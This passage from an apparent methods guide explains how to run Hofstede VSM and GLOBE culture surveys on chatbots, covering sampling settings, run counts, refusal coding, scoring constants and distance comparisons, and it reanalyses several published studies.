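A chatbot may also favor whichever answer comes first. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) gave the VSM to JEV, including a version with the answers reversed. JEV is a model that returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. With a chatbot, a researcher can reverse the order in half the runs and convert those answers back to the original numbering before averaging.

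Every VSM dimension score subtracts some average answers from others, so if a chatbot's answers are all half a point too low, the error cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the chatbot favors low numbers more on some questions than on others.

### One conversation or many

A person usually fills in the whole form at one sitting, but a researcher can start a new conversation with the chatbot for every question so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of three chatbots, did this for all its prompts. Using separate conversations is the better choice for measuring the answer to each question separately.

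If the researcher asks all the questions in one conversation, the chatbot's earlier answers become part of the input for its later ones. A chatbot that starts with several 2s may keep answering 2, and one that refuses a question may keep refusing. But a single conversation also lets the researcher see which answers go together within a run, which is why Libovický used one.

Asseri and Asseri got almost identical results whether they sent 24 questions in one request or one at a time. However, JEV handles each question in a request independently, so this result may not hold for chatbots.

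For a companion paper, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), Luther and Brown sent surveys in batches of five. Researchers who use batches should report whether the surveys shared a conversation, because five surveys in one conversation aren't independent runs. In a chat app, even a new conversation may include saved memories or the user's custom instructions, so researchers should turn these off or use the provider's programming interface.

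### Temperature

In the earlier example, a chatbot's chances of answering 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at temperature 1 were 20, 60, 15, 4 and 1 percent. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are, is 0.77 at temperature 1 and 1.10 at temperature 2.

Luther and Brown ran every chatbot at its maximum temperature. Providers set different maximums, so this can make one chatbot's answers more random than another's.

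*When AI Speaks* used temperature 0 so that other researchers could repeat its calls and get identical replies. The replies may still differ, however. JEV has no temperature setting and does not sample words, yet Asseri and Asseri got the same top answer in all 30 calls for only 83 to 89 percent of prompts, depending on the set-up. Temperature 0 also hides how likely a chatbot was to give each answer. A chatbot with a 51 percent chance of answering 2 and another with a 99 percent chance would both answer 2 every time.

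Another setting, called nucleus sampling or top-p, limits the draw to the most likely candidates. Libovický set it to 0.9, which keeps just enough candidates to cover 90 percent of the probability. In the example, this would rule out answers 4 and 5 and lower the average at temperature 1 from 2.06 to 1.95.

Temperature 1 with no such limit is a good choice for measuring the model, because the draws then follow the model's own probabilities. The provider's default settings are better for finding out what users get. Changing the prompt is no substitute for changing the settings. When Messner and colleagues added that they wanted a "non-random answer", the replies varied about as much as before.

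### How many runs, and why 50 runs are not 50 people

Messner and colleagues used 25 runs. Luther and Brown used 20 in one paper and 50 in the other, and took both figures from Hofstede's guidance on how many people to survey. A small group of people may be unrepresentative because people differ, but with a single chatbot, the number of runs should depend on how precisely the researcher needs to know its average answer.

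If the answers to a question have standard deviation $s$, the average of $n$ independent runs has a typical chance error, called the standard error, of $s/\sqrt{n}$. The individualism score combines four questions, each with a weight of 35. If the four have the same spread and are independent of one another, the standard error of the score is

$$\frac{35\sqrt{4}\,s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{70\,s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

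With the example's standard deviation of 0.77, that is about 12 points for 20 runs, 11 for 25, 8 for 50 and 5 for 100. Libovický tested four small open models and recommends at least 100 runs to get a stable average difference from human answers. Comparing the full spread of answers took several hundred runs in those tests.

Some chatbots' answers vary much less. In Luther and Brown's data, all six of Llama 3.1's default scores are values that would result if the average answer to each question were a whole number. This strongly suggests that Llama's answer to nearly every question was the same in all 50 runs, even at maximum temperature, a consistency that 50 people would hardly ever show.

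Even when the answers vary, runs aren't like people. A person who is proud of their country today will probably say so again next week, but a run has no lasting opinions. If each question is asked in its own conversation, the answers grouped as "run 7" have nothing in common except the label. A researcher who treats runs as people can also make almost any small difference between a chatbot and a country statistically significant by paying for more runs.

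Asseri and Asseri avoided this mistake by basing their statistics on 12 matched pairs of Saudi and American characters, rather than counting JEV's repeated answers as independent observations.

Libovický treats each conversation in which a model completes the whole questionnaire as comparable to a respondent, on the theory that a language model contains something like many different speakers. The results give this limited support. Libovický measured how much two groups differ in which answers tend to occur together, and found distances of 0.64 to 0.95 between pairs of countries but 1.1 to 2.1 between the models and people. The models' answers followed simpler and more rigid patterns than people's.

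More runs reduce chance error but not error caused by the wording. Once the average is reasonably stable, the researcher will learn more from trying other wordings.

### What to record

The researcher should save every reply in full and give it a code. Five codes are enough for most studies: a usable answer, a usable answer with a disclaimer, a refusal, a reply that isn't one of the options, and a technical failure. If the researcher repeats a failed question until the chatbot gives a number, they should also record the number of attempts.

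A refusal should stay blank in the scores. Nguyen and Ahmad treat the variation in a refused question as undefined, because recording it as zero would make refusal look like perfect consistency. They also warn against using the midpoint, which would record a moderate opinion the chatbot never expressed. Refusals aren't spread evenly over the questions. AceGPT, a model developed for Arabic speakers, refused Nguyen and Ahmad's question about national pride under every wording.

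The exact version and date matter because providers can update a model without announcing it. *When AI Speaks* lists dated version labels for its Claude and GPT models but an undated one for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a later reader would find it harder to tell whether that model had changed.

The chatbot's settings are also worth recording, including the seed, a number that starts the random draws and can help others repeat them. Nguyen and Ahmad found no chance variation in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they had run it at deterministic settings because its provider offers no seed. Without a record of the settings, a reader might mistake the lack of variation for a stable opinion.

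The following invented record covers two runs of the VSM question on national pride.

| Item | Run 17 | Run 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | VSM 2013, question 19, English | Same |
| Wording | Original, with all five labels, from 1 (very proud) to 5 (not proud at all) | Same |
| Added text | "Reply with one number." | Same |
| System instructions | None | None |
| Conversation | New, with no earlier messages | New, with no earlier messages |
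| Model and access | examplebot-2026-11-03, programming interface | Same |
| Date and time | November 20, 2026, 14:05 UTC | November 20, 2026, 14:06 UTC |
| Settings | Temperature 1, top-p 1, reasoning off, seed 17 | Temperature 1, top-p 1, reasoning off, seed 18 |
| Full reply | "2" | "I don't have a nationality, so I can't answer this." |
| Code | Usable answer | Refusal |
| Attempts | 1 | 1 |
| Value for scoring | 2 | Blank |

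If 41 of 50 runs produce a usable answer, researchers should publish the average of those 41 and describe what happened in the other nine.

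## Scoring Hofstede answers and comparing them with countries

A researcher can calculate the six dimension scores in a few minutes from the average answers to the VSM's 24 questions. Comparing those scores with a country's published ones is hard to justify, because every formula ends in a constant that the researcher chooses.

### From averages to scores

Write $m_1$ for the average answer to question 1, $m_2$ for question 2, and so on. The VSM 2013 formulas are

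$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Power distance} &= 35(m_7 - m_2) + 25(m_{20} - m_{23}) + C_1 \\
\text{Individualism} &= 35(m_4 - m_1) + 35(m_9 - m_6) + C_2 \\
\text{Masculinity} &= 35(m_5 - m_3) + 35(m_8 - m_{10}) + C_3 \\
\text{Uncertainty avoidance} &= 40(m_{18} - m_{15}) + 25(m_{21} - m_{24}) + C_4 \\
\text{Long-term orientation} &= 40(m_{13} - m_{14}) + 25(m_{19} - m_{22}) + C_5 \\
\text{Indulgence} &= 35(m_{12} - m_{11}) + 40(m_{17} - m_{16}) + C_6
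\end{aligned}
$$

The six $C$s are the scoring constants. They shift all the scores in a study up or down together, usually to bring them into a range of about 0 to 100.

Individualism uses the questions on time for personal life (1), job security (4), interesting work (6) and a job that family and friends respect (9). On all four, an answer of 1 means "of utmost importance" and 5 means "of very little or no importance". Suppose a chatbot's averages are 1.50, 1.80, 1.66 and 3.40. Then

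$$35(1.80 - 1.50) + 35(3.40 - 1.66) = 10.5 + 60.9 = 71.4$$

In their study of eight chatbots, Luther and Brown used a constant of 6.95 for individualism, which would make the score 78.35. The four averages in this example are invented, but GPT-5 also scored 78.35 in that study.

If the chatbot's average answer to the question about the respect of family and friends were 2.40 instead of 3.40, its individualism score would fall by 35 points. That is more than the 20-point difference between the United States (91) and France (71) in AFS-USA's *Hofstede's Dimension Values Around the World*. With no nationality named, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large also differed by 35 points on individualism, scoring 41.95 and 6.95. A one-point difference on a single question would be enough to produce that gap.

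Group averages for people rarely differ by a whole point, because each average mixes many opinions. A chatbot that gives the same answer in nearly every run has averages close to whole numbers, so its scores tend to move in large steps. The individualism score can range from −280 to 280 before the constant is added. Luther and Brown also found that the averages for 10 of the 24 questions varied by no more than 1.05 points across all chatbots and nationality instructions. One or two questions per dimension produced most of the differences.

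The large weights are another reason to leave refused questions blank. Entering a 3 rather than a 2 for national pride raises long-term orientation by 25 points.

### The default profiles of eight chatbots

These are the scores from 50 runs of each chatbot with no nationality named, with two countries' published scores for comparison.

| | Power distance | Individualism | Masculinity | Uncertainty avoidance | Long-term orientation | Indulgence | Nearest of six countries (distance) |
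|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.10 | 103.55 | 43.35 | 43.65 | 39.00 | 73.25 | United States (52.13) |
| GPT-5 | 14.10 | 78.35 | 67.85 | 29.65 | 36.50 | 83.65 | United States (87.13) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.60 | 80.45 | 32.85 | 61.65 | 16.50 | 78.05 | United States (97.91) |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.10 | 76.95 | 32.85 | 17.15 | 31.50 | 43.05 | United States (107.79) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.10 | 25.85 | 68.55 | 27.65 | 31.50 | 63.65 | United States (114.19) |
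| Llama 3.1 | 66.60 | 41.95 | 32.85 | 61.65 | 56.50 | 38.05 | Iran (67.60) |
| GPT-4 | 58.00 | 45.45 | 37.75 | 61.15 | 80.50 | 30.65 | Iran (88.50) |
| Mistral Large | 16.60 | 6.95 | 90.25 | 61.65 | 56.50 | 78.05 | Japan (179.27) |
| *United States* | 40 | 91 | 62 | 46 | 26 | 68 | |
| *Iran* | 58 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 14 | 40 | |

The distance is the sum of the gaps on the six dimensions, ignoring their signs. For GPT-5 and the United States, the calculation goes like this:

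| Dimension | GPT-5 | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 14.10 | 40 | 25.90 |
| Individualism | 78.35 | 91 | 12.65 |
| Masculinity | 67.85 | 62 | 5.85 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 29.65 | 46 | 16.35 |
| Long-term orientation | 36.50 | 25.69 | 10.81 |
| Indulgence | 83.65 | 68.08 | 15.57 |
| **Total** | | | **87.13** |

Most lists round the last two American scores to 26 and 68, which would give a total of 86.90.

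Luther and Brown call a total of up to 90 points (15 per dimension) a strong alignment and up to 120 a soft one. They don't explain these cutoffs. For scale, Saudi Arabia and the United States are 183 points apart by the scores that Asseri and Asseri list.

The total of the gaps on all six dimensions can hide a large gap on one of them. Claude Opus 4 is closest to the United States by this total, but its individualism score of 25.85 is 65 points below the American score and about the same as Saudi Arabia's 25. The other five gaps add up to 49 points. Someone who reads that Claude's default is closest to America will probably assume, wrongly on these scores, that it is individualist.

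Luther and Brown's figures fit the older American individualism score of 91 rather than The Culture Factor's lower one. Using a lower score would put DeepSeek-V3.1 further from the United States and Claude closer, by one point for each point subtracted from 91.

### Why Hofstede required matched samples

In 2013, Hofstede published a warning to users of the VSM about a study by Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa. They had given an Arabic version of the 1994 questionnaire to 329 University of Sharjah students from seven Arab societies. They compared the students' scores with Hofstede's published scores for the Arab region, which he had based on 141 IBM employees surveyed around 1970. The scores didn't match, and Fischer and Al-Issa titled their report "In for a surprise". Hofstede replied that they should have been surprised only if the scores had been similar.

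His objection was that the two groups differed in much more than nationality. If students everywhere rated job security half a point less important than IBM employees do, every country's individualism score would be 17.5 points higher in a survey of students than in a survey of IBM employees. Countries could still be compared within the student survey, because all their scores would shift by the same amount. But a researcher who compared Egyptian students with American IBM employees couldn't tell how much of the difference came from being Egyptian and how much from being a student.

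The scoring constant can remove such a shift. A researcher who surveys students in many countries can lower the constant by 17.5 so that the new scores line up with the published ones. But the researcher needs some countries that appear in both sets to know that 17.5 is the right amount. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* mentions using the constants to anchor new data to Hofstede's as an alternative to fitting the scores into a range of 0 to 100.

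The *Dimension data matrix* on Geert Hofstede's website follows this requirement by keeping VSM scores for Nepal and Sri Lanka apart from the main list. It explains that such scores may be plausible but can't be added to the list with confidence, for example because there are too few reference countries to compare them with.

Hofstede therefore didn't expect new populations to reproduce his published scores, although he said they usually reproduce the differences between countries. He thought Fischer and Al-Issa had overlooked the value of their own data, which came from seven matched groups of students. He compared the groups himself and noted, for example, that the Syrian students scored highest on power distance and the Egyptians lowest.

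A chatbot compared with published scores is in the same position as the Sharjah students. It may have a habit of rating things "very important", or the average-person wording may skew its answers. Either would shift its scores, and without a matched group of people, a researcher can't tell by how much. The researcher could tell the chatbot to play an American and set the constants so that its scores equal the published American scores, but that assumes the chatbot plays Americans accurately, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

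For this reason, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté don't directly compare chatbots' dimension scores with countries' scores in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2026). They point out that nobody has reported the constants behind the published scores. They also couldn't have brought their own scores into the usual range, because the scores of the ten chatbots they tested spanned much more than 100 points. They leave every constant at zero and look only at whether chatbot and human scores rise and fall together from country to country.

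### How the constant affects the nearest country

Comparing a single chatbot's scores with those of countries is meaningless if the researcher can choose the constants freely. Each of the six scores has its own constant, so a researcher could choose constants that make the chatbot match either the United States or Iran exactly.

Luther and Brown limited this freedom by using one set of constants for all 56 profiles. Each of the eight chatbots has seven profiles, one with no nationality named and one for each of six nationalities. For each dimension, they chose the constant that puts the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores at 50. The published scores fit this midpoint, although one caption calls it the median. The constants are 16.6 for power distance, 6.95 for individualism, 67.85 for masculinity, 86.65 for uncertainty avoidance, 31.5 for long-term orientation and 43.05 for indulgence.

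GPT-5's masculinity score is also 67.85, so its answers to the four masculinity questions cancelled out and the whole score came from the constant. That is the only reason it lies within six points of the American score. A chatbot that answered 3 to every question would get the six constants as its profile, and the nearest country to that profile would be Iran, 148.5 points away.

The rule would also penalize a perfect imitation. Suppose a study's only profiles were exact copies of the six countries. Their masculinity scores would run from 43 to 95, with a midpoint of 69, so the rule would lower them all by 19 points. Similar shifts on the other dimensions would leave every copy about 50 points from the country it copied. DeepSeek-V3.1's distance from the United States, 52, is only slightly larger.

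A midpoint depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so one unusual profile can shift all the others. The highest indulgence score, 113.05, came from Llama 3.1 when told to answer as an average person from France. The lowest, −13.05, came from DeepSeek-V3.1 answering as an Iranian. Luther and Brown don't report what happens without Llama's French profile, but recalculating from their published scores gives a highest indulgence score of 93.45 and a midpoint of 40.2. Returning the midpoint to 50 would mean adding 9.8 to the constant, which would raise every chatbot's indulgence score by the same amount.

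Llama's default indulgence score would rise from 38.05 to 47.85, which is farther from Iran's published score of 40.4 and almost equal to France's 47.8. Its total distance from Iran would grow from 67.6 to 72.7, and its distance from France would shrink from 81.6 to 72.0. France would therefore replace Iran as the country nearest to Llama's default profile, even though Llama's default answers would be the same. GPT-5 would stay closest to the United States, but at a distance of 96.9 points its alignment would no longer count as "strong".

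The constants can also distort comparisons between studies. In Luther and Brown's companion paper, DeepSeek-V3.1 was 76.25 points from the United States, compared with 52.13 in the eight-chatbot study. Almost all of this difference comes from the constants. The companion paper used different ones, including 44 rather than 31.5 for long-term orientation, and with them the DeepSeek answers from the eight-chatbot study lie 77.5 points from the United States. For GPT-5, the differing constants made the gap between the studies look smaller. Its published distances are 76.75 and 87.13, but with the companion paper's constants they become 76.75 and 102.9.

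The next table shows the nearest country to each default profile under three changes. The first leaves out Llama's French profile. The second sets each constant so that the midpoint of the 56 scores equals the midpoint of the six countries' published scores, which would remove the penalty on perfect imitation. The third keeps the published scores but uses straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the six squared gaps, which gives more weight to a single large gap.

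| Chatbot | As published | Without Llama's French profile | Midpoints of the six countries | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | United States | United States | United States | United States |
| GPT-5 | United States | United States | United States | United States |
| DeepSeek-V3 | United States | United States | United States | United States |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | United States | United States | United States |
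| Claude Opus 4 | United States | United States | United States | Iran |
| Llama 3.1 | Iran | France | India | India |
| GPT-4 | Iran | Iran | India | France |
| Mistral Large | Japan | Japan | Japan | Japan |

The two matches with Iran are fragile, so this study is not good evidence that GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 has Iranian values. Four of the five American matches hold under all three changes. The fifth, Claude's, fails only under straight-line distance, because Claude's individualism score is very low.

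The matches aren't equally secure, however. Lowering the individualism constant by 12 points, about the difference between the two studies' constants for long-term orientation, would make Iran the nearest country to GPT-4.1. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 would each keep their American match unless the changes to the six constants added up to at least 50 points. Changes that large can't be ruled out, because the right constants for a chatbot are unknown, but these two matches are the best supported in the study.

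### Comparisons that don't need the constant

The difference between two chatbots' scores doesn't depend on the constant, as long as the researcher used the same one for both. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 61.6 points higher than Llama 3.1 on individualism, and a different constant would not change that gap.

In Luther and Brown's study, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 have the most similar default profiles, 49 points apart, even though different companies made them. GPT-4 and GPT-5, both made by OpenAI, are 235 points apart, farther apart than Saudi Arabia and the United States are. A default profile therefore describes one model rather than its maker, and a result for GPT-4 is a poor guide to its successors.

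A researcher can also compare a chatbot's default answers with those it gives when told to play people from various countries. The constants cancel here too, and the samples are matched more closely than Hofstede's could be, because only the named nationality differs. In a recalculation from Luther and Brown's scores, six of the eight chatbots' default answers are closest to the ones they give as an American, including those of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, the two that looked Iranian. The defaults of DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large are closest to their answers as a French person. Straight-line distance gives the same result for all eight.

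This is better evidence of an American default than the original comparison, because it doesn't depend on the constants or on decades-old country scores. But it shows only that most of these chatbots, when told just to be "an average person", answer much as they do when told to be an average American. It doesn't show whether real Americans would answer that way, or how well the chatbots portray other nationalities.

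Asseri and Asseri used the same approach on JEV, which came out in September 2026. They averaged the profiles of its 12 American characters and of its 12 Saudi characters, and drew a line between the two averages. They then located the default profile along that line with

$$t = \frac{(b-u)\cdot(s-u)}{\lVert s-u \rVert^2}$$

where $b$ is the default profile, $u$ the American average and $s$ the Saudi average. The dot means multiplying the matching differences on the six dimensions and adding the results, and the bottom of the fraction is the squared length of the line. A value of 0 puts the default level with the American characters, and 1 puts it level with the Saudi ones.

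In English, JEV's default was closer to its Americans than to its Saudis but not much like either. Its $t$ was 0.08, near the American end of the line, but $t$ ignores how far a profile lies to the side of the line. In straight-line distance, the default was 61.5 points from the American average and 111 from the Saudi average, and almost all of the 61.5 points were sideways. The default was closer to the Americans in 15 of the 16 combinations of language and request format. The exception was in Arabic, when Asseri and Asseri described the respondent in the third person and asked which answer that person would choose. In that case, the default was about halfway between the two groups.

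JEV is an unusual model, and Luther and Brown's eight chatbots all date from 2025 or earlier. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) includes newer chatbots in its Hofstede analysis, among them GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Kimi-k2.6. In the default condition, the chatbots are told to answer "using your default judgment without adopting a culture or persona". This is closer to what most people mean by a model's own values than the average-person role is. The chatbots answer each survey question up to 20 times at temperature 1. The study also has human participants from four Asian countries. When people and chatbots answer the same questions in one study, the researcher can score both with the same constants, which is the most direct way around the problem.

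Some researchers avoid the constants by comparing only order or direction. According to Asseri and Asseri, *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* checked whether a chatbot's answers put countries in the same order as the published scores. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of image generators, checked whether the difference between images generated for two places has the same sign as the difference between the two countries' scores. These methods suit chatbots that play several nationalities, but a single default profile has no order to check.

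The best way to compare a chatbot's default answers with those of real people is question by question. If a chatbot's average answer on job security is 1.8 and a country's average is 2.3, the difference is half a point, with no weights or constants involved. Hofstede's organization doesn't publish country averages for single questions, but Gerlach and Eriksson's data include them for half of the VSM. Their mostly student samples still aren't matched with a chatbot, so a general habit such as rating everything important would affect the result. But the habit would be visible, because the chatbot's answers would differ from the country's averages in the same direction on question after question.

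Rigouts Terryn and Bulté made this kind of comparison with the World Values Survey because they lacked human averages on the VSM questions. They correlated each chatbot's answers to 23 questions with the average answers in 11 countries. The chatbots, most of them released in 2024, tended to match the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan most closely, regardless of which country the chatbot came from. People in those four countries also answer similarly, so the method can't easily show which of the four a chatbot most resembles.

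Luther and Brown's six countries didn't include Germany or the Netherlands, so a chatbot that answers like rich Western countries in general could have matched only the United States or France.

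## Scoring GLOBE answers and comparing them with societies

GLOBE scoring has no constant for the researcher to choose. Each score is an average of answers on the original scale from 1 to 7, so a chatbot's score is in the same units as a society's. This removes the biggest problem with the Hofstede comparison, but the samples still don't match. A chatbot that avoids strong answers will score differently from managers who give them, whatever society it is describing.

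Messner and colleagues were apparently the first to give chatbots the full set of GLOBE practice questions. They tested ChatGPT 3.5 and the July 2023 version of Bard, both long superseded, so the results are now of historical interest. But the method is still in use, and the paper's supplement lists the practice scores of all 62 societies, so anyone can recheck the comparison. The figures below come from the 2023 preprint. Messner lists a journal version from 2025.

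### From 39 questions to nine scores

The researchers sent each chatbot the 39 questions one at a time, in GLOBE's order, did this 25 times, and averaged the answers to each question. Most of the published averages are only possible with 24 answers, so one run seems to be missing for Bard and part of one for ChatGPT.

On most GLOBE questions, a low number means more of the dimension. For example, a 1 on the question about rules means that they cover almost all situations, which indicates high uncertainty avoidance. The researcher therefore subtracts the answer from 8, which turns a 1 into a 7 and leaves a 4 unchanged. ChatGPT's uncertainty avoidance score comes from four such questions:

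| Topic of the question | ChatGPT's average | 8 minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| Order matters more than innovation | 4.760 | 3.240 |
| People lead highly structured lives | 2.960 | 5.040 |
| Society spells out what it requires of citizens | 2.240 | 5.760 |
| Rules or laws cover almost all situations | 1.625 | 6.375 |
| **Average** | | **5.104** |

The paper's chart also gives 5.104. Its text says 4.103, evidently a slip.

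Without the reversal, ChatGPT's score would be 2.896, which would move it from Finland's level (5.016) to that of Russia (2.883), the lowest of the 62 societies. Hanges Lab's *The GLOBE Project*, a page run by GLOBE researchers, links to the scoring instructions and puts the word "correct" in capitals.

One can reproduce the paper's scores by reversing the answers to 30 questions, keeping 8 as they are, and leaving out the question about how aggressive people are. The chatbots answered that question, but the GLOBE Project doesn't use it in any practice score. One reversed question is odd because it asks whether people are generally physical or non-physical, and "physical" answers raise the score for gender egalitarianism.

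| | ChatGPT | Bard | Finland | Australia | United States | Range of the 62 societies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance | 5.10 | 4.30 | 5.02 | 4.39 | 4.15 | 2.88 to 5.37 |
| Future orientation | 4.17 | 4.29 | 4.24 | 4.09 | 4.15 | 2.88 to 5.07 |
| Power distance | 4.24 | 4.37 | 4.89 | 4.74 | 4.88 | 3.59 to 5.80 |
| Institutional collectivism | 4.50 | 4.46 | 4.63 | 4.29 | 4.20 | 3.25 to 5.22 |
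| Humane orientation | 4.30 | 4.10 | 3.96 | 4.28 | 4.17 | 3.18 to 5.23 |
| Performance orientation | 4.03 | 4.58 | 3.81 | 4.37 | 4.49 | 3.20 to 4.94 |
| In-group collectivism | 4.78 | 4.48 | 4.07 | 4.17 | 4.25 | 3.18 to 6.36 |
| Gender egalitarianism | 3.14 | 3.60 | 3.35 | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.50 to 4.08 |
| Assertiveness | 3.27 | 4.04 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 4.55 | 3.38 to 4.89 |

ChatGPT's assertiveness score is lower than that of any society in the survey. It may have been describing unusually unassertive people, or it may have misread the scale. On all three assertiveness questions, a higher number means less assertive, and a model could easily treat a 5 as "fairly assertive". If it did, reversing its answers would correct the score to 4.73, near the top of the range. A researcher can test for this by swapping the two ends of the scale in half the runs.

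### The nearest societies

Messner and colleagues measured how far each chatbot was from each society with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of the previous section:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(b_k - s_k)^2}$$

Here $b_k$ is the chatbot's score on dimension $k$ and $s_k$ is the society's. Between Bard and Australia, for instance, the biggest gaps are 0.37 on power distance and 0.31 on in-group collectivism. The nine squared gaps add up to about 0.48, and the square root gives a distance of 0.70. For comparison, the United States is 0.45 from Australia and 2.49 from Hungary.

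ChatGPT's nearest society was Finland, at a distance of 1.205, followed by French-speaking Switzerland at 1.289. English-speaking Canada, China and Australia came next, all between 1.47 and 1.55. Bard's nearest society was Australia, at 0.696, followed by English-speaking Canada, the United States, the Black South African sample and Israel, all below 1. Hungary, Russia, Greece, Morocco and Guatemala were the five farthest societies from both chatbots. Hungary was 3.493 from ChatGPT, and Russia was 2.908 from Bard.

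The United States came only 22nd on ChatGPT's list, behind Japan, Malaysia, Egypt, Indonesia and China. Most of that gap comes from assertiveness and uncertainty avoidance. So this test gives little support to the idea that ChatGPT 3.5 described an American society, though the ranking could change a good deal if the model misread the assertiveness scale.

The two chatbots were 1.389 apart, which the paper calls a relatively low difference. But Bard was closer to 12 of the 62 societies than to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT was closer to Finland and French-speaking Switzerland than to Bard.

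### English and economic competitiveness

Messner and colleagues had predicted that the chatbots would resemble English-speaking countries and economically competitive ones, reasoning that these supply more of the training text. They tested this with a regression, which estimates how the distance changes with one characteristic of a country while the others stay the same. The characteristics were the country's score on the World Economic Forum's 2019 Global Competitiveness Index and whether each of ten languages was a main language there.

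A country ten points higher on the index was about 0.21 closer to ChatGPT and 0.23 closer to Bard. A country with English as a main language was 0.42 closer to ChatGPT and 0.50 closer to Bard. None of the other nine languages made a statistically significant difference. Together, the characteristics accounted for 41 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's distances and 43 percent in Bard's.

The English result held when the researchers added population and linguistic diversity to the analysis, and when they replaced the competitiveness index with national income and internet use. National income had no clear relationship with the distances, and internet use had a weak one. The researchers also estimated how much of the data would have to show no effect before the main results lost statistical significance. For English, that share was 36 percent with ChatGPT and 45 percent with Bard.

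These tests check whether other characteristics of countries might explain the pattern, but not whether it comes from how the chatbots use the answer scale.

### A respondent who always answers 4

Bard's most common answer was the midpoint, 4, on 30 of the 39 questions. When asked whether people are tough or tender, it seems to have answered 4 in 23 of 24 runs. A simple check is to find the societies nearest to a respondent who answers 4 to every question without reading it. A reverse-scored 4 is still 4, so this respondent scores exactly 4 on all nine dimensions. The distances below for this respondent are calculated from the society scores in the supplement.

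| Rank | Nearest to Bard | Distance | Nearest to the always-4 respondent | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Australia | 0.696 | Australia | 1.210 |
| 2 | Canada (English-speaking) | 0.725 | Czech Republic | 1.231 |
| 3 | United States | 0.875 | Netherlands | 1.285 |
| 4 | South Africa (Black sample) | 0.906 | United States | 1.388 |
| 5 | Israel | 0.959 | Qatar | 1.407 |
| 6 | Netherlands | 1.073 | Canada (English-speaking) | 1.409 |
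| 7 | England | 1.161 | Israel | 1.410 |
| 8 | Switzerland (French-speaking) | 1.290 | England | 1.459 |

The two lists share six of their eight societies, including the top one. Across all 62 societies, Bard's distances correlate at 0.81 with those of the always-4 respondent, and ChatGPT's at 0.62.

Managers in English-speaking and other rich countries tended to rate their societies moderately on the dimensions where societies differ most. In-group collectivism is 4.17 in Australia and 6.36 in the Philippines, and power distance is 4.74 in Australia and 5.80 in Morocco. A chatbot that keeps its answers near 4, the midpoint of the scale, will therefore score closer to Australia than to the Philippines or Morocco. A chatbot that picks numbers from 1 to 7 at random will too, because its answers also average 4.

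This affects the regression too. The six societies where English is most people's first language (Australia, English-speaking Canada, England, Ireland, New Zealand and the United States) are on average 0.85 closer to Bard than the other 56 societies are, and 0.57 closer to ChatGPT. But they are also 0.68 closer to the always-4 respondent, which has no training text. This comparison is cruder than the regression, which counts more countries as English-speaking and takes competitiveness into account. Even so, the link with English can't be taken as evidence of a cultural leaning until someone runs the same regression on the always-4 respondent's distances and finds a clearly weaker effect.

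Closeness to the midpoint explains only part of Bard's ranking. Bard was 0.696 from Australia, while the always-4 respondent was 1.210 away. The Czech Republic is second on the always-4 list but was 1.966 from Bard. The societies farthest from the always-4 respondent are the Philippines, South Korea and Morocco, while those farthest from Bard were Russia, Hungary and Greece. Bard's answers therefore give some evidence of a resemblance to Australia and Canada, but much weaker evidence than the original ranking suggests.

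ChatGPT used the scale more freely than Bard, and its distance from the always-4 respondent was 1.882, compared with Bard's 1.122. However, its distance from Finland, 1.205, is about the same as the always-4 respondent's distance from Australia. A respondent who always answers 3 is even closer to a society, at 1.06 from Albania, with scores that range from 3.4 to 5 because only some questions are reversed. With 62 societies to choose from, a distance of about 1.2 is easy to reach by chance.

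The same problem occurs in other surveys. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) compared models with groups of people on several opinion surveys. How well a model matched a group was highly correlated with the entropy of the group's answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the options. A model can thus seem to share a group's opinions because of how evenly the group's answers are spread.

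People also have answering habits, and the GLOBE Project lists cultural response bias first among the issues researchers should watch for. A country's managers may have avoided the ends of the scale for reasons unrelated to what their society is like. A chatbot with the same habit would then match the country even if the two disagreed about everything else.

Every GLOBE study of a chatbot should include this check, which takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet. The researcher would report the chatbot's distance from a hypothetical respondent who always gives the chatbot's most common answer, the list of societies nearest to that respondent, and the correlation between the respondent's distances from the societies and the chatbot's. If the respondent and the chatbot have nearly the same list of nearest societies, the study has mostly measured the chatbot's tendency to answer cautiously.

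It also works for the VSM, where a respondent who gives the same answer to every question gets the six scoring constants as a profile. With Luther and Brown's constants, that profile was closest to Iran's.

### Repeats, angles and French

Twenty-five runs were enough. If the answers to different questions are independent, the standard error of ChatGPT's uncertainty avoidance score is about 0.07, far too small to matter for distances above 1. Messner and colleagues reached the same conclusion because ChatGPT's answers varied about as much as Bard's, but that doesn't show 25 runs were enough, since both chatbots' answers could vary too much.

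They also replaced Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two profiles and ignores their length. Bard's five nearest societies stayed the same, but their order changed slightly. For ChatGPT, Malaysia moved from ninth to first and Finland moved to second. All 62 societies had a similarity between 0.96 and 1 with both chatbots. Cosine similarity is poorly suited to these scores because it measures angles from a point where every score is zero. The GLOBE scale starts at 1, so almost any two profiles lie in nearly the same direction from that point.

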